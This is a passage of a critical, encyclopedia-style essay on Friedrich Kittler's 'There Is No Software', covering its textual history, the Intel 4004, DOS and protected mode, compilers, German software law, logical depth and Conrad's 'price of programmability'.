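# Friedrich Kittler's "There Is No Software"

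## Kittler's 1992 essay and the machine it describes

*There Is No Software* is a short 1992 essay by the German literary scholar and media theorist Friedrich Kittler. Kittler follows the programs on an ordinary personal computer down, layer by layer, to voltages in silicon. He concludes that software, understood as something separable from the machine that runs it, does not exist. He also claims that people who type on computers have stopped writing, and that layers of programs keep them away from the hardware they have paid for.

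Kittler (1943–2011) came to computers from German literature. Monoskop's *Friedrich Kittler*, an online biography and bibliography, lists a doctoral thesis on the Swiss writer Conrad Ferdinand Meyer and, at the time of the essay, a professorship of modern German literature in Bochum. His first major book, *Discourse Networks 1800/1900* (1985), is about the technologies and institutions a culture uses to select, store and process data. Kittler thought that these determine what people in a period can write and even think. O'Gorman, in *Friedrich Kittler's Media Scenes*, gives the central example. Around 1800 writing was the only general medium, and readers had to hallucinate sights and sounds as they read, until film and the gramophone made that skill obsolete. In the preface to *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* (1986 in German), Kittler states his thesis as "Media determine our situation". Fliethmann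 (2011), in *Introduction*, contrasts this with the Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan's view that media are extensions of the human being, which Kittler's theory rules out.

### Two English texts

The essay first appeared in English, in *Stanford Literature Review* 9.1 (spring 1992). Two German printings followed in 1993 under the title "Es gibt keine Software", which is probably why some scholars, including Horn in *There Are No Media*, date the essay to 1993. The online journal CTheory published it on 18 October 1995, and John Johnston reprinted it in 1997 in *Literature, Media, Information Systems*, a volume of Kittler's work.

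The CTheory text differs from the 1997 book version. The book version opens with a joke about the pop singer Barry McGuire and an "explosion" of signs that Kittler prefers to call an implosion. It also mentions "the paper I am actually reading to you" and, near the end, "certain Dubrovnik observers" who might be tempted to recognise man in the machines he predicts. These passages look like the remains of a talk. In the CTheory text, Kittler begins with "Grammatologies of the present time", borrowing Jacques Derrida's word for a theory of writing. He also apologises to users of Windows and UNIX for discussing only Microsoft's DOS.

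Some of the smaller differences between the book and CTheory versions can mislead readers. In the book, letters shrink over six "orders of decimal magnitude", a factor of about a million, but CTheory has "six decades", which a reader could easily take for sixty years. In the book's last lines, engineers minimise the noise that it would be *impossible* to eliminate, but CTheory prints "possible", which defeats the point of the sentence.

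### From transistors to programming languages

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. In a circuit, a high voltage represents 1 and a low voltage represents 0. A few transistors wired together can combine these signals, for example by outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers connect many of these combinations to build a processor, the part of a computer that carries out instructions. A microprocessor is a processor on a single chip.

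The instructions are patterns of 1s and 0s too. On the Intel 4004, the chip at the centre of Kittler's essay, the pattern 1000 0010 makes the processor add the number in register 2, one of its sixteen small temporary stores, to a running total. Such patterns are called machine code, or "opcode" in Kittler's essay. Few people can work in machine code for long, so programmers use assembler, a notation in which the same instruction reads "ADD 2". A program, also called an assembler, translates this notation into machine code. In a high-level language such as C, the programmer writes something like "total = total + price", and a program called a compiler translates it for the processor that will run it.

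Kittler describes this stack using "extension", a term from logic for the things an expression refers to. In the 1997 text, an opcode refers to a configuration of the hardware, the assembler refers to the opcode, and high-level languages refer to the assembler. The online CTheory version is missing a clause here, so the high-level languages disappear and the assembler refers to "that very assembler", which makes the passage baffling. Someone copying the text probably skipped from one "whose extension is" to the next.

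A personal computer of around 1990 also needed a BIOS and an operating system before anyone could use it. The BIOS, a set of basic input and output routines stored in a chip, starts the machine and handles the keyboard, screen and disks. The operating system, in Kittler's case DOS, runs on top of the BIOS, finds files, loads them into memory and passes control to the program the user requested. In his main example, Kittler traces the starting of the word processor WordPerfect down through these layers.

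### Turing's machine

Kittler contrasts all this with a theory that predates the chip. In a paper that Kittler dates to 1937, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on an endless paper tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a finite table of rules fixes what the machine writes on the square, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing showed that one such machine can do the work of all the others. If another machine's table is written on the tape as a string of symbols, this universal Turing machine looks up the rules and follows them. The result then doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, which is the idea behind the ordinary notion of software.

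The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the bolder claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Kittler calls this "Turing's proof". Logicians usually call it a thesis, because "whatever a person could calculate by following fixed rules" is an informal notion. A proof would need a formal definition of that notion, and the thesis in effect proposes one. Turing did prove that the universal machine exists and that no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems.

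This slip does little damage, since nearly everyone in the field accepts the thesis. Kittler's next step is weaker. He writes that because differences between pieces of hardware no longer count, the hypothesis "in its strongest or physical form" holds that nature itself is a universal Turing machine. But the fact that Turing machines can imitate one another does not settle whether one of them can simulate every physical process, including the weather, which is a question for physics. Kittler himself does not believe the physical Church-Turing hypothesis. He treats it as the creed of the computing world, and his complaint that it "has finally gotten rid of hardware itself", leaving an empty place for software to fill, does not depend on the bad inference.

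In a note in the CTheory text, Kittler says he cannot understand how Turing could define the computable numbers as real numbers and then call them countable, meaning that one could list them one by one. This suggests that he was less comfortable with the mathematics than his tone implies. Turing's two claims are consistent, because each computable number has a finite rule that produces its decimals, and one can list the rules. The computable numbers, which include pi, are therefore a countable part of the real numbers, even though no list can contain all the real numbers.

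### The Intel 4004 and the last act of writing

In the book version, Kittler says, "As one knows without saying, we do not write anymore." He says the last historical act of writing "may well have been" the drawing of the 4004, a chip Intel made for a Japanese maker of desk calculators. In his account, Intel's engineers laid out some dozen square metres of blueprint paper in the early 1970s and drew about two thousand transistors and their connections by hand. Machines then shrank the drawing to the size of a chip and wrote it into silicon.

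Kittler counts the chip drawing as writing in the old sense because people put marks on paper that other people could read. The drawing's product was a set of marks too small to see which, unlike the marks of a pen or printing press, "are able to read and write by themselves". On his account, engineers then stopped drawing chips by hand because the chips had become too complex. They turned to computer-aided design, in which the present generation of chips is used to compute the layout of the next.

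Most of Kittler's physical description is accurate. Aspray (1997), in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor*, the fullest history of the project, reports that the finished chip had 2,300 transistors, up from an estimated 1,900 when Intel proposed it in October 1969, so "two thousand" is a fair round number. Elektor's *The Birth of the Microprocessor* confirms that Intel staff designed and laid out each chip in the set by hand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits*, operators at the time cut such designs into a plastic film called rubylith, and an optical process reduced the film to the mask from which the factory printed the circuit.

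The word "last" is harder to defend. The Computer History Museum also has a picture of a computer-aided design system that Fairchild, the company Intel's founders came from, was running on an IBM mainframe in 1967, before the 4004 was drawn. Kittler himself mentions that the later 8086 chip took 64 square metres of paper, so drawing continued for several generations of processors after the 4004. The change he describes did happen, but it was gradual and began before the date he gives. Aspray does include a detail that would have suited Kittler well. Federico Faggin, the engineer who completed the 4004, recalled using one when he needed a tester for newly made 4004s.

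Kittler credits Marcian "Ted" Hoff with "constructing" the microprocessor and does not mention Faggin. Hoff's main contribution was the concept, and Aspray gives him a relatively minor role in the detailed work. Cass (2018), in *Chip Hall of Fame*, writes that neither Hoff nor his colleague Stanley Mazor was a chip designer, and that the project stood still for months until Intel hired Faggin in April 1970. Faggin then settled the open questions of architecture, prepared the final logic and circuits, and worked out the layout, with help from Mazor and from Masatoshi Shima, an engineer at the customer, Busicom. Kittler suggests that drawing up this design may have been the last act of writing. Faggin put his initials on its edge, so every 4004 carries a microscopic "F.F."

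The reason the chip was built is more awkward for the essay. Busicom's engineers brought a design that needed twelve specialised chips, even after Shima had trimmed it. Hoff thought this too complicated and, according to Aspray, proposed building a simple general-purpose computer and programming it to behave like a calculator, with the program in a memory chip. This would need only four types of chip. Busicom later added features to several models by changing the program. So Kittler's main example of writing in hardware came from a decision to move work from wiring into programs. He could reply, correctly, that the program was still in silicon. But the engineers reduced the number of chip types by relying on a distinction between the machine and what it was programmed to do.

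Kittler also calls the 4004 "an almost perfect demonstration of a Turing machine". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a Turing machine has an endless tape and the 4004 could address only 1,280 half-bytes of data and 4K bytes of instructions. Going by the capacities Aspray gives for the separate memory chips, the sets that Intel sent to Busicom for testing held only 1,024 bytes of program and 80 bytes of data, about one line of typing. A device with a fixed amount of memory has a fixed number of states, so some tasks that are trivial for a Turing machine, such as checking whether two strings of any length match, will eventually be too big for it. The phrase works better for half of Turing's machine, the reading head with its table of rules, which the 4004 resembles. With an endless tape attached, the 4004 could serve as the working part of a universal machine, as could every processor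 since. Kittler knows about the memory limit, and later in the essay he uses it to argue for putting hardware first.

Kittler's claim about writing itself makes more sense as a statement about marks than about composing sentences, which people still do at the keyboard, as Kittler did when he typed the essay. A person writing with a pen makes a visible mark that any literate person can read. Pressing a key instead starts a chain of operations that ends in electrical charges in memory cells. A program draws the letter on the screen from those charges, and nobody can read the text without a working machine. Kittler's summary is that "we simply do not know what our writing does."

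Few people who used ink knew its chemistry, and they could write without knowing it. This is a good objection to the line about not knowing, but a weaker one to the points that stored text is unreadable without the machine and that the machine goes on copying and altering it when nobody is looking. If Kittler is right, human beings no longer do all the reading and writing, which is a narrower and much better claim than "we do not write anymore".

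### Three readings of the title

In *The Other Software*, McWilliams distinguishes two claims in the essay, that every layer reduces to voltages and that the layers obscure the machine for the sake of intellectual property. Kittler writes that "there is no software at all", but almost immediately qualifies this by adding that there would be none if everyday languages did not surround computer systems. Elsewhere he makes the narrower claim that software does not exist "as a machine-independent faculty".

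The reduction claim is that software does not exist because it is nothing but voltage differences in hardware. The weaker dependence claim is that software exists, but only in and through particular hardware. The concealment claim is that layers of software hide the machine from its users.

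## Starting WordPerfect: from a typed command to voltages, and how the user is shut out

All three readings use the same example. The user of an IBM AT, a personal computer from 1984, types WP under DOS and presses Enter. A few seconds later, the word processor WordPerfect fills the screen. Kittler describes what the machine does in between.

### What happens after Enter

DOS treats a file as a program only if its name ends in .COM or .EXE, and it allows at most eight characters before that ending. "WordPerfect" has eleven, so the manufacturer can use the full name in advertising, but typing it does not start the program. Typing WP does, and Kittler jokes that this seems to bring back "truly magical power". He thinks software manuals add to the illusion, because their writers describe WP as an agent that changes the screen's colours and rules over the machine's memory.

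WordPerfect is not yet running when the user presses Enter. The command shell, the part of DOS that waits for typed commands, reads the letters and looks on the disk for a file of that name. (Kittler writes "eight-bit file names", but he must mean eight characters, since eight bits hold only one.) DOS then has to turn relative addresses into absolute ones. WordPerfect's programmers could not know which part of a customer's memory would be free, so the addresses in their file count from the start of the program. If DOS loads the program at address 20,000, it has to change an instruction's reference to address 500 into 20,500, or the instruction will fetch the wrong data. DOS then passes control to the program's first instruction. Kittler calls WordPerfect a "slave" at this point, since everything it does still has to run under DOS.

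DOS depends on the BIOS in the same way, and the BIOS depends on a physical event. No program is running when the user switches the machine on, so the first reset has to come from a hardware signal, which puts the processor into a fixed state. The processor then fetches its first instruction from a fixed address in the BIOS chip, and the BIOS loads the first piece of DOS from the disk.

Beneath the BIOS there are only instructions and the circuits that carry them out. Some instructions, such as "call" and "return", are named like human actions. A call stores the address of the next instruction and jumps to another part of the program, and a return fetches the stored address and jumps back. Kittler says all such operations come down to "signifiers of voltage differences". In the five-volt circuits of the period, a voltage near five represented a 1 and a voltage near zero represented a 0. Chips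 of the widely used TTL type read anything above 2 volts as 1 and anything below 0.8 volts as 0, and engineers kept signals out of the range between.

### From voltages to "no software at all"

Kittler compares this descent with the formalism of the mathematician David Hilbert. Hoping to prove that mathematics contains no contradictions, Hilbert proposed treating a theory as strings of signs, with rules for deriving one string from another, and ignoring what the signs mean. Kittler takes his summary from the logician Stephen Kleene, who describes a formalised theory as a system "of sentences as sequences of words, which are in turn sequences of letters". Kittler concludes that once meaning is removed and only letters are left, "there is no software at all".

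Tracing the typed command down to voltages shows that WordPerfect cannot run without DOS, DOS without the BIOS, or the BIOS without current in silicon. To conclude from this that there is no software, Kittler also needs the premise that a thing which consists entirely of something else does not exist. He never states this premise, and it would also rule out hardware, because a transistor consists entirely of silicon and a few other materials.

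Hilbert's formalism doesn't help Kittler here, because it sets meaning aside but keeps form. In the same passage, Kleene says that we can tell "by reference to the form alone" which strings are sentences and which are axioms. A proof also has the same form in chalk as in ink. This is very close to the ordinary idea of software as a pattern that different machines can carry, so the quotation supports the view Kittler is attacking.

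Kittler then qualifies his denial by pointing to the "environment of everyday languages" around computers, which he says consists of "letters and coins, of books and bucks". He seems to mean that software exists because people name it, write manuals for it and sell it, and not because of anything in the machine. This is more plausible than flatly denying that software exists, but it is also a weaker claim. Money similarly depends on people's habits, since without them a banknote is only printed paper, yet nobody concludes that money doesn't exist.

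### McWilliams's objections

McWilliams had already called Kittler's argument an "essentializing reduction to voltages" that leaves out the programmer. In a longer version of the critique, published in Leonardo Electronic Almanac's *DAC09* (2012), he gives several reasons why we cannot determine what a program is from voltages.

Programmers can write the same piece of software in different languages. For example, C and BASIC versions of a small program that changes file names to lower case will put the processor through different instructions, and so through different voltages, but do the same job. Nothing in the machine determines which version is better, because speed and economy of memory only matter relative to what somebody wants from the program. McWilliams concludes that writing code is no more about manipulating voltages than writing music is about manipulating vibrations.

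Kittler's own example shows that the same program can correspond to different voltages, even when no second language is involved. If DOS loads WordPerfect at address 20,000 on Monday and at 30,000 on Tuesday, the corrected addresses differ, and so do the voltages in the memory cells that hold them. Everyone, including Kittler, would still say the user had started the same program twice.

Kittler could answer that this sameness is in the everyday language around the machine, where his qualification puts it. On this view, the circuits switch, and people decide that two series of switchings count as one program. This is partly right, because a person has to read the patterns on the disk as file names before the two results look alike. But the decision isn't arbitrary, because anyone can check that both versions leave the same patterns on the disk when given the same list of files. A description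 of the voltages alone would include every difference between the two runs but miss what they have in common.

McWilliams also argues that some code runs without ever becoming voltages in a chip, because programmers run it in their heads. A programmer who knows what a line will do before trying it has already simulated it, though more slowly and less exactly than a computer would. Otherwise, programming would be "just smashing together symbols" and hoping they work.

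Kittler could reply that a brain is hardware too, since it also works with electrical signals, and that nobody's brain is big enough to run all of WordPerfect. This would preserve the claim that software always needs something physical to run on. But Kittler would have to give up his stronger claim that software belongs to the particular machine it runs on. The same few lines would be running on a chip and in a brain, which is all most people mean when they call software independent of the machine.

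Stopping the descent at voltages raises a further problem. As McWilliams points out, 1 is already "just a name for five volts" and 0 a name for ground, and even this is a simplification, since a range of voltages counts as each. Engineers design circuits to treat 4.9 volts and 4.6 volts alike, despite the physical difference. Kittler might welcome this as one more layer of naming, since he says himself that the descent could continue to ever smaller scales. But then he can't single out voltages as what is really there, and he needs some other reason for stopping at the hardware.

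McWilliams's last objection is political. If software is only voltages, then a virus that ruins a country's economy, a simulation that leads to a cure and a game of Minesweeper all do the same thing. This is a serious problem for Kittler in particular, because the second half of his argument is about what software does to people. He can't say both that software doesn't exist and that it hides the machine from its owner. To argue that it hides the machine, he needs the weaker claim that software is real but depends on hardware.

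### Icons and privilege levels

Kittler thinks the concealment is systematic. He quotes a programming handbook on how BIOS services hide the details of controlling the hardware. He adds that, by the same logic, DOS hides the BIOS and WordPerfect hides DOS. In his view, two recent changes had closed this "system of secrecy".

One was the graphical interface, in which the user clicks on pictures instead of typing commands. Kittler says that such interfaces "dispense with writing itself" and so hide the whole machine. This exaggerates what the typed command revealed. A user who types WP learns no more about address correction than one who clicks on an icon, and the operating system loads the program either way. But typed commands do have an advantage that fits Kittler's concern with writing. A DOS user can save a series of them in a file to read, change and run again, which is already a simple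 kind of programming, while a series of clicks leaves nothing comparable.

The other change was protected mode, one of two operating states of the AT's processor, the Intel 80286. In the other, real mode, the processor works like the older 8086, and any program can read or overwrite any part of the operating system. In protected mode, the processor checks what each program tries to access. Intel's *80286 and 80287 Programmers Reference Manual* (1987) describes four privilege levels, from 0 (most trusted) to 3 (least trusted). In Intel's example, level 0 holds the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, switches between tasks and controls input and output. Level 1 holds services such as file access, and level 2 holds additions such as a database manager. Ordinary applications like WordPerfect run at level 3.

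The operating system divides memory into segments and gives each segment a level. A level 3 program can use data at level 3. If it tries to use data at levels 0 to 2, the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the operating system with an error. The program cannot jump straight into the kernel's code either. It has to go through a gate, an entry point set up by the system's designers, and it gets only the services behind that gate. The operating system can also deny the program the instructions that communicate directly with the disk, keyboard and screen.

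Kittler calls this "protection software", but the processor's circuits make the checks. This fits poorly with the essay's complaint that software hides hardware, because here the hardware keeps the user out. His main example has a similar problem, since DOS runs in real mode and the person typing WP on an AT was not locked out of anything. Kittler was objecting to where personal computers were going, and he was right about the direction. Microsoft's Windows 3.0 could already use protected mode in 1990, and today nearly every operating system for Intel's line of processors depends on it.

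### The 1991 essay "Protected Mode"

Kittler had made this complaint at greater length in his 1991 essay "Protected Mode". According to a review in the magazine Mediamatic, he argued there that anyone studying power as the French philosopher Michel Foucault did should look for it in the chip as well as on the surface of the screen. He saw the division between real and protected mode as a return of military logic, in which the public gets part of a technology while military researchers keep its core secret. On this account, users get what they need rather than what they want.

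In *Close Writing. Friedrich Kittler und die Digital Humanities*, Niebisch reads the 1991 and 1992 essays as both describing how the computer industry turns people into users who can no longer work on the machine at a technical level. Kittler noticed that computer handbooks warned readers that programming close to the machine would drive them mad. Niebisch thinks Kittler is recommending this supposed madness as a way of not submitting to the companies that make computers and software.

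The engineering history doesn't fit the story of a secret core well. Smotherman, in an online history of protection hardware, traces the idea to three projects between 1957 and 1959, more than twenty years before the 80286. In one, John McCarthy at MIT wanted several people to share an expensive computer at once. He proposed registers that would hold the limits of each program's memory, so that one person's mistake could not destroy another's work. MIT later ran its time-sharing system, CTSS, on an IBM 7094 with two banks of memory, one for the supervising program and one for users' programs. A user's program could not switch banks or carry out input and output instructions. If it tried, the machine passed control to the supervisor.

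Kittler's suspicion of a military connection has some basis, since one of the early machines in Smotherman's history, the D825 of 1962, was a command-and-control system with a privileged mode. But privileged mode did the same job there as at MIT, and Intel advertised the 80286 for the same purpose, as a processor for multi-user, multitasking systems in which information needed protection "from misuse or accidental loss".

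McWilliams defends hiding in general. He argues that one person can keep only so much in mind, so a programmer has to be able to trust that a part will work as described and stop thinking about it. He compares this to a car, whose pedals and steering wheel spare the driver from thinking about the engine. He grants that this can leave people "at the mercy of the designers". New cars are increasingly hard to repair in a home garage, and users can hardly alter a popular program if its makers don't share the source code, the text that the programmers wrote.

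This concession is where Kittler's complaint about power still has force. On a shared machine, protection keeps users from harming one another. A personal computer usually has one owner, and in protected mode that owner's programs run at the least trusted level, while an outside company writes the code for level 0. Intel also let programmers mark code as "execute-only", so that the processor will run it but other programs cannot read it. Intel's *80286 and 80287 Programmers Reference Manual* gives the reason as preserving "the privacy of the code", so the hardware was meant to provide secrecy as well as reliability.

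The reviewer for Mediamatic described software as just a limited tool that other people designed, and thought that only believers in "conspiracies and ghost stories" would feel robbed by it. But it matters who designed the tool and whether its owner can change it. The chip does not determine who the designers are. Minix, a small operating system whose author published its source code for students, also ran in the 80286's protected mode, so a student could read the kernel, rewrite it, compile it and run the result at level 0. The power that worried Kittler comes mostly from control over the kernel and its source code, and privilege levels make that control easier to enforce.

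### Are high-level languages one-way functions?

Kittler also explains the hiding mathematically, claiming that the growing hierarchy of high-level languages "works exactly the same way as one-way functions" in cryptography.

A function is one-way if a computer can quickly calculate the output for any input, but has no practical way to take the output of a typical input and find any input that produces it. "Quickly" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. The usual example is multiplication. A computer can multiply two prime numbers of several hundred digits almost instantly, but an ordinary computer using known methods would take far too long to recover them from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though cryptographers rely on several functions that seem to be one-way.

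Kittler says that these functions "hide an algorithm from its result". This isn't quite right, since the algorithm can be public and the thing that is hard to find is the input. For his comparison to work, the function has to be the compiler, the input has to be the source code and the output has to be the machine code. A very short program in C shows where it goes wrong:

```c
/* cost of the whole order, in cents */
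int order_total(int price, int quantity) {
    return price * quantity;
}
```

A compiler for the AT might turn this into six instructions, here in assembler notation:

```
push bp
mov  bp, sp
mov  ax, [bp+4]
imul word ptr [bp+6]
pop  bp
ret
```

The two middle lines do the work. They fetch the first number and multiply it by the second, and the other four are housekeeping. A programmer who knows the processor can translate all six back into C in a minute:

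```c
int f(int a, int b) { return a * b; }
```

This does the same job as the original, so working backwards was easy. But the comment and the names are gone, and no amount of computing can recover them. A function that multiplied the width of a room by its length would compile to the same six instructions, so the machine code doesn't show whether the numbers were prices or metres. The product of the two primes, by contrast, determines them completely, and the only obstacle is the time it takes to find them.

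Kittler could say that WordPerfect is much longer than six instructions, and that in practice nobody outside the company could understand its machine code. Reconstructing a program of that size would take months of skilled work, even with good tools. But the difficulty doesn't grow explosively, as cryptographers would want, and a company can make the work unnecessary by releasing the source code. McWilliams notes that a variable's name doesn't affect the machine but matters a great deal to the next programmer who has to understand the code. The compiler discards what the programmers wrote for other people, such as these names, so customers who buy only the compiled file never see it.

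## A court ruling and a combination lock: the argument for putting hardware first

Customers who bought a compiled file like WordPerfect also had to accept a licence to use it. Kittler thinks software does not exist apart from a machine, and that this is why the people who trade in it insist so loudly that it is property. He points to such licences, the trademarks on WP and WordPerfect, and dongles, which are small plugs that a customer had to attach to the computer before an expensive program would run.

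The dongle is a bad example for Kittler. Companies supplied dongles because anyone could copy a program from one AT to another in a few minutes, and the copy worked as well as the original. If programs couldn't be separated from their machines, nobody would have needed a device to restrict where they ran.

Kittler also says that Turing's proof made the idea of mental property in algorithms meaningless. He presumably means that a universal machine can run anyone's algorithm, so no algorithm belongs to a particular machine or maker. But a printing press can also print anyone's book, which is why publishers wanted copyright. He adds that a copyright claim for algorithms had recently succeeded in the United States, but he doesn't name a case. American copyright covers a program's text, and the statute expressly excludes procedures and methods of operation, so he may have been thinking of a patent.

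### The German decision of 1985

According to Kittler, German "criminal law" had given up the idea of software as mental property and now defined it as a material thing. In his account, the high court reasoned that no program would ever run without electrical charges in silicon. He cites an article in the computer magazine c't and quotes a German phrase from it that calls programs embodiments of an intellectual achievement, and therefore things.

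The decision, file number I ZB 8/84, dates from 2 May 1985. The "I" stands for the First Civil Senate of the Federal Court of Justice, so this was not a criminal case. German lawyers cite the decision under a title that means "data-processing programs as goods", and the dispute seems to have been about registering a trademark.

Another civil senate of the same court relied on the 1985 decision in a November 1987 judgment, which the legal publisher Haufe has put online. A firm had ordered a computer with an operating system and two programs for translating the language Basic into machine code. The order came to 68,750.55 marks, of which 4,438.02 was for the two translators. The translators were faulty, and the buyer refused to pay for any of the order. The judges held that the law on faulty goods, written for physical things, also covers a faulty program, at least by analogy. Citing the 1985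 decision, they said that the buyer of a standard program gets a data carrier with the program embodied in it, and "to that extent" a physical thing.

The judges also said that a program's economic value lies in its stored information and sequences of commands, which are intangible, and that faults usually lie there and not in the disk. They compared the purchase to buying a book or a record. The physical thing they meant was a tape or diskette, which a customer can carry from one computer to another, so their reasoning doesn't support Kittler in tying software to the processor that runs it.

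The buyer's refusal to pay raised a second question that is even more awkward for Kittler. The judges accepted that the buyer could return the translators, but they sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the buyer could also return the computer, which had nothing wrong with it. The answer depended on whether people in the trade would regard the machine and the programs as a single item. If software were only a state of the hardware, a faulty program would be a faulty computer, and the lower court would not have needed to decide this.

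German law had not given up treating software as mental property either. As Haberstumpf explains in *Grundsätzliches zum Urheberrechtsschutz von Computerprogrammen nach dem Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs*, parliament added programs to the copyright act as works of language, with effect from 1 July 1985. The Federal Court had ruled on copyright in a debt-collection program on 9 May, one week after the decision Kittler cites. So that summer the disk was legally a thing and the program on it could be a literary work, just as a novel is both a copyrighted text and a stack of paper. Kittler, a literary scholar, might have made more of the program's status as a literary work.

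Courts have since classified software in different ways, depending on the law's purpose. In a 1988 tax case in Haufe's collection, the judges called an application program an intellectual tool and an instruction to the machine. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1997), held that someone who buys software for permanent use owns the data carrier that embodies it.

The EU's Court of Justice, in *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), went further and required no physical carrier. Software Incubator had promoted another company's program, and when that company ended the agreement, Software Incubator could claim compensation as an agent only if the program counted as "goods". The High Court in London awarded it £475,000. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2018, holding that software supplied electronically is not goods. The Court of Justice ruled that a download with a permanent licence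 can be a sale of goods, whatever the medium. The buyer can't have been paying for hardware, because the download is stored as electrical or magnetic states in hardware the buyer already owned.

### Logical depth

Mathematics might be able to define the mental property in a program, even if the law could not. Kittler describes research at IBM by the physicist Charles Bennett on a measure called logical depth. In the passage Kittler quotes, Bennett locates the value of a message in the work that its originator did and that the receiver "is saved from having to repeat". Logical depth measures this work as roughly the number of steps a universal Turing machine needs to produce a string of symbols from the shortest program that can do so, or from one nearly as short. Bennett includes programs that are nearly as short because a slightly longer program is sometimes much faster.

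A million random digits contain as much information as possible in the sense of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, because nobody can predict any of them from the others. But the shortest program for them is little more than a print command followed by the digits. It finishes after about a million steps, so the string is shallow. The first million digits of pi look just as irregular, yet a program of a few lines can generate them. With a simple method, calculating them takes trillions of steps, and someone who receives the digits avoids this work. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps and only somewhat longer programs, so pi is not very deep, but it is deeper than noise.

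Kittler thinks that a number like this could replace the inexact everyday notions of originality, authorship and copyright, except that no machine can compute it. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for a string, one would have to try every shorter program. Some of these run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which. Kittler thanks the Austrian writer Oswald Wiener for the point.

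Logical depth would be a poor measure of authorship even if a machine could compute it. It depends only on the string, so a pirated copy is as deep as the original. The choices in a novel that no reader could have worked out add nothing to its depth, because they count as unpredictable. And Bennett can count steps on any universal machine only because the choice of machine makes little difference, so the measure that Kittler admires for its rigour rests on the assumption that the hardware hardly matters.

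### Endless tape and real machines

Kittler generalizes from the court's reasoning about electrical charges to "the indispensability and, consequently, the priority of hardware". He is arguing against systems theorists, who would say that whether one sees hardware or software depends on one's point of view. But being indispensable doesn't give hardware priority, just as a printed novel needs paper but can be printed on any paper.

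His better argument is that the limits of real machines reach into their code. Turing's imaginary machine has unlimited tape and time, and no real machine has either. Kittler gives the eight-letter file names of DOS as an example, though he admits it is trivial. It is also the wrong kind of example, because the limit was in DOS and not in the machine. Xenix, a version of UNIX that IBM sold for the same AT, allowed fourteen letters.

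The serious case is the simulation of nature. Kittler quotes the physicist Brosl Hasslacher of Los Alamos on how scientists put a continuous process on a digital computer. They first discretise it, or cut it into steps, and the compiler then reduces the result to binary numbers sized to suit the machine.

Suppose a cup of coffee is 60 degrees warmer than the room, and at every moment it cools at a rate of 10 per cent of the difference per minute. The exact solution leaves it 22.1 degrees warmer than the room after ten minutes. A computer that works in one-minute steps subtracts 10 per cent of the difference ten times and gets 20.9. With six-second steps it gets 22.0. With twenty-five-minute steps it subtracts 250 per cent at once, so the coffee is 90 degrees colder than the room after the first step and 135 degrees warmer after the second. These swings don't happen in real coffee and come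 entirely from the programmer's choice of step length.

Binary arithmetic adds errors of its own. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the machine has to cut off its digits. Hasslacher also complains that such arithmetic gives the bits unequal weight. In an eight-bit whole number, an error in the first bit changes the value by 128 and an error in the last bit changes it by 1. He says this can produce "spurious singularities" when the machine calculates processes in which small differences grow. These are points where the calculated values become infinite although nothing in the natural process does.

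Hasslacher concludes that the computer produces a "synthetic microworld" whose structure is arbitrary. This is too strong for the coffee, because a programmer can halve the step and see whether the answer changes. He has a better case for the weather, where small errors grow until the forecast is worthless. But programmers choose the step size and the way of cutting, so two programs on one computer can produce different microworlds. A 1985 industry standard also specifies how processors should round, so that one program can give the same results on different machines. Neither fact suggests that hardware comes first.

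Hasslacher gives Kittler better support against the physical Church-Turing hypothesis. He says that people who treat the world as a computer are "injecting an algorithmic behavior" into it without evidence. This seems right, since a good digital forecast doesn't show that the weather itself follows a program.

### Pi and the "body of real numbers"

Kittler calls nature "the body of real numbers". "Body" looks like a literal translation of *Körper*, the German term for what English-speaking mathematicians call a field, a set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. He thinks digital machines have hardly any access to these numbers, which explains why he is perplexed to find pi among Turing's computable numbers.

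Pi belongs there because a finite rule produces its decimals. One such rule starts with two polygons, one drawn just inside a circle of diameter 1 and the other just outside it. The inner perimeter is smaller than pi and the outer one is larger. Doubling the number of sides brings the perimeters closer together, and at 96 sides both begin 3.14. To get more decimals, one keeps doubling until the perimeters agree to that many places. Turing calls pi the limit of a "computably convergent" sequence, meaning that the rule supplies the approximations and also shows how accurate they are.

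Most real numbers have no such rule, so Kittler is right that a digital machine can't compute them all. But every measurement gives a finite number of digits. A physicist who measures a length to twelve digits can't tell whether the next ones follow a rule, and a computer can store all twelve.

### The combination lock and the price of programmability

The last part of the essay depends on the work of the computer scientist Michael Conrad, who wrote about the "price of programmability" (CTheory prints "prize"). The story begins with Shannon, who proved in his 1937 master's thesis that telephone relays can carry out logical operations. Two switches in a row let current through only if both are closed, which gives "and", while two side by side let it through if either is closed, which gives "or".

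In the passage Kittler quotes, Conrad compares a combination lock with a computer that simulates one. A lock with three dials of ten digits has a thousand settings, and its owner can choose which one opens it. This is programming only in a very limited sense, because the wheels and bolt are made for one job and can't be rearranged to do another, such as adding up a bill.

The simulated lock stores the right combination and compares it with the digits the user enters. Each digit takes four bits, so the computer compares twelve pairs of bits. Two bits are equal if both are 1 or both are 0, which a few standard switches can check. If all twelve pairs match, the computer signals "open". The same kinds of switches, arranged differently, can add numbers. Conrad calls the computer "structurally programmable" because a designer can build its behaviour from a standard set of parts.

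Kittler concludes that programmability has "nothing to do with software" and belongs to hardware alone. Programmability is a property of hardware, and he is right that silicon is unusually good at it. But programmability is a capacity to carry out different procedures. To say how the computer differs from the lock, Conrad has to mention the various things one could set the computer up to do, and most people call these programs.

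This limitation comes from keeping the parts separate. A switch that reacted to everything its neighbours did could not do the same job wherever a designer put it. Kittler explains that the transistors on a chip share nearly the same temperature, but silicon oxide isolates them from one another electrically. Without this isolation, every element can act on every other, so a million elements have about a trillion interactions, or half that if each pair counts once.

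Citing Conrad, Kittler says that the possible interconnections in a programmable machine grow at most as the square root of the number of elements. For a million elements, that would be a thousand. The figure can't be right if it means the wires on a chip, because a million transistors that each connect to at least one other have at least half a million connections.

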